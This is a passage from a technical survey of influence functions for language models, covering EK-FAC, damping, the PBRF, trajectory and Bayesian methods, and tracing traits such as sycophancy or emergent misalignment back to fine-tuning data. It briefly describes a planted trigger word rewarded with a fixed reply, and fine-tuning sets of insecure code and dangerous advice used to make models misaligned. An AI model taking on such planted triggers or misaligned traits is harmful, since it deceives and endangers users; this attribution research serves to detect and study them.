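| DROP | 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP | 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DROP | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE | 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RACE | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| RACE | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Accuracy fell further with EK-FAC than with random removal in every row, so the loss was a workable proxy for accuracy here. EK-FAC's advantage over TracIn was smaller and less consistent. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters less after a single epoch of training, which is all the model had on these two datasets.

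They measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used for scoring, which made the test more lenient. Each question is worth 0.02 in accuracy, and the standard deviations across runs were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06. The formula estimates the effect of one example, but the largest removals took out a quarter of the data. They also ran the experiment on fine-tuning data, although their main study concerns pretraining.

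### The expected score of a judged trait

For a trait such as sycophancy, there is no correct answer whose loss we could use. But we can let the model reply to a prompt many times and have a judge, often another language model, score each reply. If $S(c)$ is the judge's score for reply $c$, the observable is the expected score

$$J(\theta)=\sum_c p(c\mid x;\theta)\,S(c).$$

The judge sees only the text, so $S(c)$ doesn't depend on the parameters. The gradient passes through the probabilities alone. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

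$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_c S(c)\,\nabla_\theta p(c\mid x;\theta)=\mathbb E_{c}\big[S(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(c\mid x;\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathbb E_c$ is the average over replies sampled from the model. The influence on the expected score is therefore the average of score times influence on log-probability. The judge can be a step function or a person, because nobody has to differentiate it. If $S$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the probability of refusing, and dividing its gradient by $J$ gives the average over refusals from the shutdown case.

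In practice we replace the expectation with an average over a finite sample, which can be very noisy. Suppose the model has two possible replies, equally likely, with scores of 90 and 92, and a document raises the log-odds of the second reply by a small amount $d$. The expected score rises by $0.5d$, but a single sample gives an estimate of either $92\times0.5d=46d$ or $90\times(-0.5d)=-45d$.

Subtracting a constant from the scores helps. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log p$ over the model's own replies is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so

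$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_c\big[(S(c)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(c\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

for any constant $b$. With $b=91$, both samples in the example give exactly $0.5d$. Real replies vary in far more ways than this, so some noise remains. Rare traits are harder still. If 1% of replies show a trait, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains none, and then the estimate is zero for every training example.

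The clearest published use of this observable comes from robotics. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained robots to imitate human demonstrations and asked which demonstrations helped them succeed. They scored a success as 1 and a failure as -1, and used the log-probabilities of the robot's actions. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. In a physical task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without toppling another book stacked on top. Removing the demonstrations with the worst scores raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. The original robot had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, and many of the removed demonstrations taught this association.

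One result from Agia and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the formula. In another task, the original robot failed every time, yet the scores ranked demonstrations of a better strategy highly, and retraining raised success rates to 84% to 88%. If every attempt scores -1, subtracting $b=-1$ makes the estimate zero for every demonstration. The raw scores should also average to zero over enough attempts. The useful ranking must have come from the small sample or from the approximations they made for their kind of model, not from the true gradient of expected success.

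For language models, *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) derives the influence of a training prompt on expected reward, averaged over test questions, and uses it to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. *BXRL* (2026) distinguishes this kind of target from the log-probability of a single action. It points out that influence scores for both targets leave out how an update during reinforcement learning can change the data that the model collects later.

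Attribution based on sampled text can be unstable, as a controlled experiment shows. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small language model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then looked for the rewarded replies with several gradient methods. Matching training steps to the gradient of the behaviour found these replies with a precision of 0.38 to 0.42 across three training runs, compared with about 0.09 by chance. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without specifying any behaviour, did about as well (0.39 to 0.42).

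Nautiyal also scored individual replies, controlling for fluency. The measure was the probability that a reply with the behaviour outranks one without it, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.624 for one sample of replies and 0.526 for a fresh sample from the same model. The gradient of the trigger word was more dependable. It aligned with the target in all three runs when the target came from replies where the word had actually occurred, but not when Nautiyal had placed the word at the start of a reply.

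### A direction inside the model

*Concept Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kowal and colleagues, replaces the text of the reply with something the model computes while processing it. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations. Interpretability researchers have found directions in this space that seem to correspond to traits, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$ and $v$ is the direction, the observable is their dot product, and the influence is

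$$f_v(\theta)=v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta),\qquad \mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\theta).$$

(The paper leaves out the minus sign.) The direction stays fixed while the parameters change. Activations at layer $\ell$ depend only on that layer and the ones before it, so the query gradient is zero for all later layers. EK-FAC, which Kowal and colleagues use, treats layers as independent, so a training example that acts only through later layers gets a score of zero even if it changes what the model writes.

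They tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and ranked the examples by influence. They then removed either the most or the least influential examples, retrained on the rest, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's replies were from 0 to 100.

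Concept Influence separated the data best on all four datasets. Ordinary influence functions that used the average gradient of the model's five most evil replies also worked. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of the data could make the model more evil than training on all of it. With the insecure code, the model scored near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected part.

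The ranking of methods was less clear in the other tests. For sycophancy, Projection Difference, which needs less compute, did best on the opinions and the medical advice. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions again did worse than the methods that used a direction, but the insecure code didn't make that model misaligned at all, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

Projection Difference needs no gradients. For a training prompt $x$ with answer $y$, it compares the activations for $y$ with those for the model's own answer $y'$:

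$$v^\top\big[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\big].$$

Vector Filter is simpler still and keeps only $v^\top a_\ell(x,y)$. Kowal and colleagues derive both methods from Concept Influence. They replace both the inverse Hessian and the matrix that links the test prompt to the training example with the identity, and they replace the loss gradient with a difference in activations. They call the results first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't bound the error of these steps, so only experiments can show whether the approximations work.

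On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the behaviour being judged, as with extreme opinions and evil replies. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, because it measures only what a text resembles and a wrong sum doesn't look evil.

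Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers. This raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then kept only the examples that each method rated safest. With 5% of the data chosen by Vector Filter, the model still scored 67 on instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence ranked slightly below ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections and above them when it kept more than 10% of the data. About 2% to 3% of the OpenAssistant data is toxic, and a resemblance test should catch openly toxic text. The evil scores were also low throughout, so the methods could differ by only one or two points out of 100.

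The retraining results are some evidence that the direction measures the trait, because data chosen with the direction changed what the new models wrote, and the judge scored their replies rather than their activations. The three methods that use a direction also tended to rank the data alike, which suggests that the choice of $v$ matters at least as much as the curvature matrix.

A direction can track the subject of a text as well as its attitude. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts, and looked at which features influenced a violent reply about revenge. Ordinary influence functions picked out generic concepts, including legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to conspiracy theories and criminality, but its top feature was for statements about the history of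 slavery and race relations. That feature appeared almost entirely in misaligned examples in this dataset, but filtering on it in a more ordinary dataset could remove honest writing about that history.

A trait may also be too widespread to filter out. Nautiyal cites research by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread across an entire preference dataset, so filtering with a probe (a direction trained to detect the trait) would have discarded much of the data. Fine-tuning could also change how the model represents a trait, and because $v$ stays fixed, it could end up measuring something else. One could check for this by measuring both the activation and the judged score after retraining to see whether they still correlate.

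## Computing the parameter response and multiplying the factors

For every observable, the query gradient multiplies the same parameter response, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z_m,\theta^\star)$. This expression usually has no clear meaning for a large network, so researchers compute a substitute.

### Flat directions, negative curvature and early stopping

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Its prediction is the product $ab$, and its only training example has a target of 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab=1$ fits perfectly. At $(a,b)=(1,1)$ the Hessian is

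$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with a curvature of 2 along the direction (1, 1) and zero along (1, -1). The formula divides by each curvature, so it has no value here. There is also no single minimum whose movement we could follow. A network with more parameters than training examples can have a great many such flat directions.

If training stops early, at (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is 0.25. The Hessian has entries of 0.25 on the diagonal and -0.5 elsewhere, so its curvature along (1, 1) is -0.25. The training gradient is (-0.375, -0.375), and dividing by the negative curvature gives a response with the wrong sign, (-1.5, -1.5). This response lowers the prediction, although more weight on the example should raise it towards 1.

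The gradient isn't zero at this point either, although the derivation of the formula assumes it is. Developers rarely train a large model to a minimum, because of the cost and the risk of overfitting. If we changed the data slightly and resumed training, most of the parameters' movement would come from the unfinished training rather than the change in data.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

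The loss depends on the parameters only through the model's outputs $\hat y$, which for a language model are the logits. Applying the chain rule twice splits each example's Hessian into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal L = J^\top H_{\hat y}\,J+\sum_k\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2\hat y_k .$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\hat y}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The sum on the right contains the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves it out and averages what remains over the training data:

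$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top H_{\hat y,i}\,J_i .$$

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so $H_{\hat y}$ has no negative curvature, and therefore neither does $G$. In the two-parameter model stopped at (0.5, 0.5), $G$ has a curvature of 0.5 along (1, 1), which restores the correct sign. Its curvature along (1, -1) is still zero.

Damping deals with the zeros by adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Writing $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, the working formula is

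$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^s)^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the response in the two-parameter model is (0.625, 0.625), and the prediction rises as it should.

### The question that the damped formula answers

These repairs look like approximations to the Hessian, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that they correspond to a different question. They defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives the parameters that minimise a modified objective. With the sign of $\epsilon$ used here, it is

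$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta),\hat y_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal L(z_m,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

$D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above its tangent at the old ones:

$$D_i(\hat y,\hat y^s)=\mathcal L_i(\hat y)-\mathcal L_i(\hat y^s)-\nabla_{\hat y}\mathcal L_i(\hat y^s)^\top(\hat y-\hat y^s).$$

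For half the squared error, this is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, which does not depend on the correct label. The first term of the objective therefore penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data, even where those predictions are wrong. The last term penalises changes to the parameters.

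At $\epsilon=0$ both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum of this objective even if it was never a minimum of the training loss. The derivation from the first section therefore applies. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the outputs is zero at $\theta^s$, so the term that Gauss-Newton omits vanishes and the Hessian of the whole objective is exactly $G+\lambda I$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for a different object. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces the PBRF because the original formula performs poorly on neural networks, and finishes with the same chain rule.

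The damped formula gives the rate at which the observable would change if we started from the current model and began to lower the loss on $z_m$, while keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. It does not involve training from scratch.

### Where the difference from retraining comes from

Bae and colleagues measured how much each change to the question matters. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained in a series of ways that came progressively closer to the formula:

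1. Retrain from the original starting point.
2. Continue training from $\theta^s$. The difference from the previous result is the warm-start gap.
3. Add the penalty on movement of the parameters (proximity gap).
4. Replace the training loss with the Bregman divergence (non-convergence gap).
5. Linearise the network and approximate the loss by a quadratic (linearisation error).
6. Use the influence estimate from an approximate solver (solver error).

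The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs at consecutive stages, measured on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
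| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The sum of the distances is an upper bound on the total difference, because the steps can partly cancel. In all three neural networks, nearly all of the difference comes from the steps that change the question being answered. Linearising contributes little when one example is removed, but it contributed much more when Bae and colleagues removed large parts of the data. The transformer, the closest of these models to a modern language model, has the largest linearisation error in the table.

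Another experiment supports their account of the non-convergence gap. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of training for longer. On the clothing images, the correlation between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss rose from 0.05 to 0.69.

Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" because they don't regard them as errors. This view is reasonable for the non-convergence gap, since few people who ask about a document want to know what more training would have done. It is less convincing for the warm-start gap, because a copyright holder who asks what the model would have been like without a certain book is asking about a model trained from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, and they leave open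 how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that matter.

Increasing the damping $\lambda$ shrinks the last two errors, because it makes the equations easier to solve and keeps the parameters where the linear approximation is good. But it also widens the proximity gap.

### One solve per query

The three factors can be multiplied in either order, because $G+\lambda I$ is symmetric. In practice the computation goes as follows:

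1. Compute the query gradient, $q=\nabla_\theta f(\theta^s)$.
2. Solve $(G+\lambda I)\,v=q$ for $v$.
3. For each candidate document, compute the training gradient, take its dot product with $v$, and reverse the sign.

With 10 queries and a million documents, solving once per query takes 10 solves, while computing every document's parameter response first would take a million. Either way, we compute a million training gradients and 10 million dot products, and get the same scores.

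The difference matters because each solve can be expensive. LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used, starts from $r_0=q$ and repeats

$$r_j=q+\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

after which $\alpha r_j$ approaches the solution. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient. The step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the stiffest direction, which makes progress slow in the flat ones. If the damped curvature is 100 in the stiffest direction and $\alpha=0.01$, then a direction with a damped curvature of 0.1 loses only 0.1% of its remaining error per step, and needs about 4,600 steps to come within 1%. Stopping sooner underestimates the response in flat directions, much as extra damping would. At 1,000 steps per solve, 10 solves take 10,000 steps, and a million solves take a billion.

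When we solve per query, computing the training gradients takes most of the compute. Grosse and colleagues point out that doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. One remedy they used was to keep only the 10,000 sequences with the best keyword match to the query, which favours sequences that share words with it and can miss more abstract matches. The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it.

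Queries can share one pass through the data only if all their solved query vectors fit in memory. Each layer's part of $v$ is a matrix, and Grosse and colleagues found that they could replace it with a rank-32 matrix with almost no loss of accuracy. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this means storing about 660,000 numbers instead of 67 million, so hundreds of queries can share a pass.

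### Storing the training gradients

Another option is to compute the training gradients once, compress them with a random projection and store them on disk, so that new queries need no further passes over the training data. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with recomputing the gradients, using GPT-2 and 232,585 training sequences. Scoring a batch of queries took 20 hours with EK-FAC, which recomputed the gradients, and 211 seconds with LoGra, which stored them. LoGra was less accurate and needed 575 GiB of storage, against 2.1 GiB for EK-FAC. Reading from disk took about 96% of LoGra's 211 seconds. The paper's own method stores each layer's projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices and also compresses the curvature matrix. With the same projection and the strongest compression, this cut the time to about 7 seconds.

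These times exclude the initial pass that writes to disk. That pass computes the same gradients as scoring one batch of queries directly, so storage saves no time for 10 queries that we ask only once. Storage helps when new queries keep arriving for the same model and there is enough disk space. Kreer and colleagues cite up to 87 TB for TrackStar's index of C4, a large collection of web text.

Compression isn't always necessary. The gradient of a linear layer is a product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for data attribution, can store these two factors instead of the full matrix with no loss of accuracy. For the layer described above, the factors take less space than the matrix if the text is shorter than about 3,277 tokens.

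### EK-FAC

A layer with 67 million weights has a Gauss-Newton matrix with about $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, even if we ignore its interactions with other layers. EK-FAC makes this manageable by assuming the matrix has a particular structure, which it fits once for each model.

Let $a$ be the layer's inputs for one token and $d$ the gradient with respect to its outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix $d\,a^\top$, so this layer's block of $G$ is an average of products. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

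$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes dd^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[dd^\top\big]=A\otimes S .$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. In this layer, $A$ and $S$ together have about 285 million entries, and we can invert the whole block by inverting each of them separately. If we arrange the layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$, the undamped solution is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. The gradients $d$ must come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because using the actual training tokens would give a different matrix.

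K-FAC would be exact if the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $d$ were independent. When they aren't, its estimate of the curvature can be too low or too high. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that $a=2$ and $d=2$ for half the tokens, while both are zero for the other half. The averages of $a^2$ and $d^2$ are both 2, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 4, but the true curvature is the average of $(ad)^2$, which is 8. If instead $d$ is 2 only when $a$ is zero, the true curvature is zero, and K-FAC still gives 4.

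The eigenvalue correction fixes this. EK-FAC finds the perpendicular eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together determine directions for the whole block, and measures the average squared gradient along each direction. In the single-weight example, it would give the correct values of 8 and zero. EK-FAC then solves by rotating the query gradient into these directions, dividing each entry by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotating back.

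Grosse and colleagues also rely on this correction to handle text, where a sequence's gradient is a sum over related tokens. If the $T$ token gradients were independent, the average square of their sum would be $T$ times that of one token, and if they were identical, it would be $T^2$ times. Token gradients may be nearly identical along a direction for the text's topic, and closer to independent along one for grammatical roles. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then measure the curvatures from the full sums. The directions can still be wrong, and more data would not fix that.

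They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. They held the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fixed along with the embeddings and normalisation. A training sequence that affected the completion only through the fixed parameters would therefore score zero.

They set the damping $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. There is no agreed value. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their networks, and Kreer and colleagues used $10^{-8}$ for EK-FAC in an image experiment.

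Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, and storing it takes a lot of memory. For a layer whose output is four times as wide as its input, the extra matrices take 5.25 times as much memory as the weights, and Grosse and colleagues had to break them into smaller blocks for their largest models. Once EK-FAC is fitted, each new query needs only matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA has to start again. In their tests, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well. ASTRA, a newer method that Kreer and colleagues describe, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. The solver corrects some of EK-FAC's errors but takes hundreds more steps per query.

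### How damping changes a ranking

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A's training gradient is (-10, 0) and document B's is (0, -0.1). B's gradient is a hundred times smaller, but it lies in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

| Damping | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
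| 0.001 | 9.99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 9.52 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

B ranks first when the damping is below about 0.009, and A ranks first when it is higher. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature. That rule gives a damping of 0.05 here, which puts A first.

A small $\lambda$ favours documents whose effects lie in flat directions. These might be the only documents about some obscure fact, but small errors in the measured curvature also change the score most in flat directions. A large $\lambda$ weights all directions equally, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product between the two gradients, which is equivalent to using the identity matrix for the curvature. The dot product estimates the effect of one small training step on the document. That step may raise the observable while also disturbing the model's predictions on everything else.

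### Following the training run

Other methods estimate the effect of a document by following it through training. If a document shifts the parameters by $\delta$ at step $t$, the next step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$ and Hessian $H$, turns the shift into $(I-\eta H)\delta$. Multiplying over all the remaining steps gives the influence of that one use of the document:

$$-\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_sH_s)\Big]\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\theta_t).$$

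The query gradient comes from the final model, as before. The product in brackets describes how much of the original shift remains. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula and attributes it to Hara and colleagues. The formula doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it can distinguish a document seen early in training from the same document seen late.

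The connection with the inverse Hessian is easiest to see if the gradients and curvature stay constant and the document takes part in every one of $K$ steps. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the surviving shifts add up to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^K}{c}$$

for each unit of training gradient. This approaches $1/c$ as training goes on, which is the classical response. With $\eta=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the different responses compare as follows:

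| Response per unit of gradient | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Hessian, no damping | 1 | 1,000 |
| Inverse Hessian, damping of 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| Following all 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 9.95 |
| Adding up the steps without the product | 10 | 10 |

Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, comes close to the effect of stopping after $K$ steps. So damping not only makes the matrix invertible but also reflects that a real training run ends before the parameters move far in a flat direction. The last row shows the error from ignoring later training, which would have erased most of the shift in the stiff direction.

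TracIn makes that simplification. It computes both the training and query gradients at several saved checkpoints and sums their dot products, weighted by the learning rate. SOURCE is closer to the full calculation. It divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and multiplies the results. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, avoids these approximations. It fixes the data order and all other randomness, then differentiates the observable backwards through the whole training run. This gives the exact derivative for that run, but each new observable requires another backward pass through training.

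The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales every parameter's update. Removing a document changes these averages too. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that accounts for this. In one GPT-2 experiment, their version raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.43 to 0.83.

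### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid computing the parameter response altogether. They consider a whole distribution of parameters $w$ around the trained ones, $w^*$, in which settings with a lower loss are more probable:

$$p_\gamma(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L(z_i,w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

Let $\beta_i$ be the weight on example $i$, with a present value of 1. The observable's average over the distribution is a ratio of two integrals, both of which contain the factor $e^{-\beta_i\mathcal L(z_i,w)}$. Differentiating the ratio with respect to $\beta_i$ gives

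$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[f]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathbb E\big[f\,\mathcal L(z_i)\big]+\mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(z_i)\big]=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathcal L(z_i,w),\,f(w)\big).$$

The influence is minus the covariance between the example's loss and the observable. Suppose that in three random draws of the parameters, a document's loss is 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, while the log-probability of a completion is -5.0, -5.1 and -5.2. The completion is more likely in the draws where the document is more likely, so the covariance with the loss is negative, at -0.01, and the influence is +0.01. This calculation doesn't use a query gradient, so the observable can be a non-differentiable quantity such as accuracy.

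If the distribution is narrow and roughly Gaussian, its covariance matrix is $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss, and the leading term of the Bayesian influence is

$$-\nabla f^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L(z_i),$$

which is the damped influence formula again, with $\gamma$ as the damping. (Because the losses are summed, $\gamma$ corresponds to $N\lambda$.) Further terms involve the curvature of the observable and of the example's loss, which the ordinary formula ignores.

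To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues take gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. At each draw, they run the model on every training example and every query, and record the losses. With 2,000 draws, 10 queries and a million documents, this takes about 2 billion forward passes. EK-FAC would need a million training gradients plus the initial fit, so it is much better for searching a large corpus.

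The Bayesian method can be faster than EK-FAC when there are few documents. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 sequences against 18 queries, which takes the Bayesian method 836,000 forward passes at 2,000 draws. EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices on a million examples, and for a 2.8-billion-parameter model the matrices took up 41 GiB on disk. On the largest models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster. The number of passes doesn't seem to explain such a large difference. Part of the reason may be that Kreer and colleagues ran EK-FAC with a memory-saving option that moves some of the work to the CPU. On an image model with only 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

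The Bayesian method also gives the influence of every training token on every query token from the same draws. Its weakness is that nobody has a reliable way to choose the sampler's step size or $\gamma$, which ranged from 300 to 50,000 across the experiments. For language models, the results depended heavily on such choices.

### Gradients from different checkpoints

The damped formula evaluates both gradients and the curvature matrix at the same parameters, because a gradient is only meaningful relative to the parameters at which we compute it. When the behaviour belongs to a fine-tuned model and the documents come from pretraining, it is easy to mistakenly take the query gradient from the fine-tuned model and the training gradients from the pretrained one.

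The two-parameter model gives an extreme case. The settings (1, 1) and (-1, -1) both predict 1. For a training example with a target of 2, the training gradient at (1, 1) is (-1, -1) and the gradient of the prediction is (1, 1), so more weight on the example raises the prediction. The prediction's gradient at (-1, -1) is (-1, -1), and combining it with the training gradient from (1, 1) gives a negative influence, which has the wrong sign. Fine-tuning seldom moves a model that far, but the same error can occur to a lesser degree.

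The chain rule shows what is missing. Pretraining produces $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and fine-tuning turns this into $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, so

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\nabla_\theta f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\;\frac{\partial\theta_{\text{ft}}}{\partial\theta_{\text{pre}}}\;\frac{d\theta_{\text{pre}}}{d\epsilon}.$$

The middle factor describes how fine-tuning changes a small shift in the pretrained model. For gradient descent it is a product of terms $(I-\eta H)$, as in the formula that follows a training run. Leaving it out means assuming that fine-tuning preserves every shift in full. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 500 steps, a shift survives almost completely in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0.001, but practically disappears where the curvature is 10. If a pretraining document taught the model a rude style that fine-tuning then removed, the mixed formula could still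 give the document a high score for the assistant's tone.

Computing everything at the fine-tuned parameters is consistent, since the PBRF doesn't require them to minimise the pretraining loss. But the result estimates the effect of training the finished assistant a little more on the document, which may be quite different from the document's effect during pretraining. Grosse and colleagues avoided the mismatch in the shutdown case by computing everything on pretrained models. Fine-tuning that adds new weights causes a further difficulty, because a query gradient for those weights has no counterpart in the pretrained model.

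The same caution applies to stored gradients. Liu and colleagues allow a gradient cache to be reused for new queries and other attribution methods only if it contains gradients from the checkpoints the method requires. If the model is trained further, the cached gradients are still those of the earlier model.

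## The training example's gradient: tokens, length and choice of loss

A document enters the influence formula only through its training gradient, which sums contributions from all its tokens. In a 200-token document, only three tokens may state the fact we are tracing.

### Scores for single tokens

As before, let $a_t$ be a linear layer's inputs at position $t$, and $d_t$ the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its outputs there. The layer uses the same weights $W$ at every position, so the chain rule adds up the positions:

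$$\nabla_W\mathcal L(z)=\sum_t d_t\,a_t^\top .$$

Let $U$ be this layer's part of the solved query vector, $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$, arranged in the shape of $W$. Its dot product with $d_ta_t^\top$ is $d_t^\top U a_t$, which gives each position a score:

$$\tau_t=-\sum_{\text{layers}} d_t^\top U\,a_t,\qquad \sum_t\tau_t=\mathcal I_f(z).$$

We can also divide the same total by predicted token, because the document's loss has one term for each. The two divisions differ because attention carries information forward, so a layer's output at one position affects the predictions of all later tokens. Here is an invented example for the training text "Paris is French":

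| Layer's output at | Through predicting "is" | Through predicting "French" | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| "is" | none | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total for the predicted token | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Splitting the influence by position assigns most of it to "Paris", while splitting it by predicted token assigns most of it to "French". To interpret a training text with its influential tokens highlighted, a reader needs to know which split the highlighting uses.

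Grosse and colleagues describe a cheap way to score predicted tokens. We shift the parameters slightly along $v$ and see how each token's log-probability changes:

$$\tau_k\approx\frac{\log p(z_k\mid z_{<k};\theta^s+\alpha v)-\log p(z_k\mid z_{<k};\theta^s)}{\alpha}.$$

This needs only forward passes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* makes a similar comparison between two updated copies of the model but takes the absolute difference, so a token that works against the completion can score as high as one that supports it.

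The score for a predicted token matches a real training run in which the token stays in the text but its prediction is left out of the loss, which drops one term from the sum. Deleting a token such as "Paris" from the text would also change the activations at every later position, and therefore every later term in the sum. Grosse and colleagues call the definition ambiguous for a token's role as input. They consider rescaling the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input.

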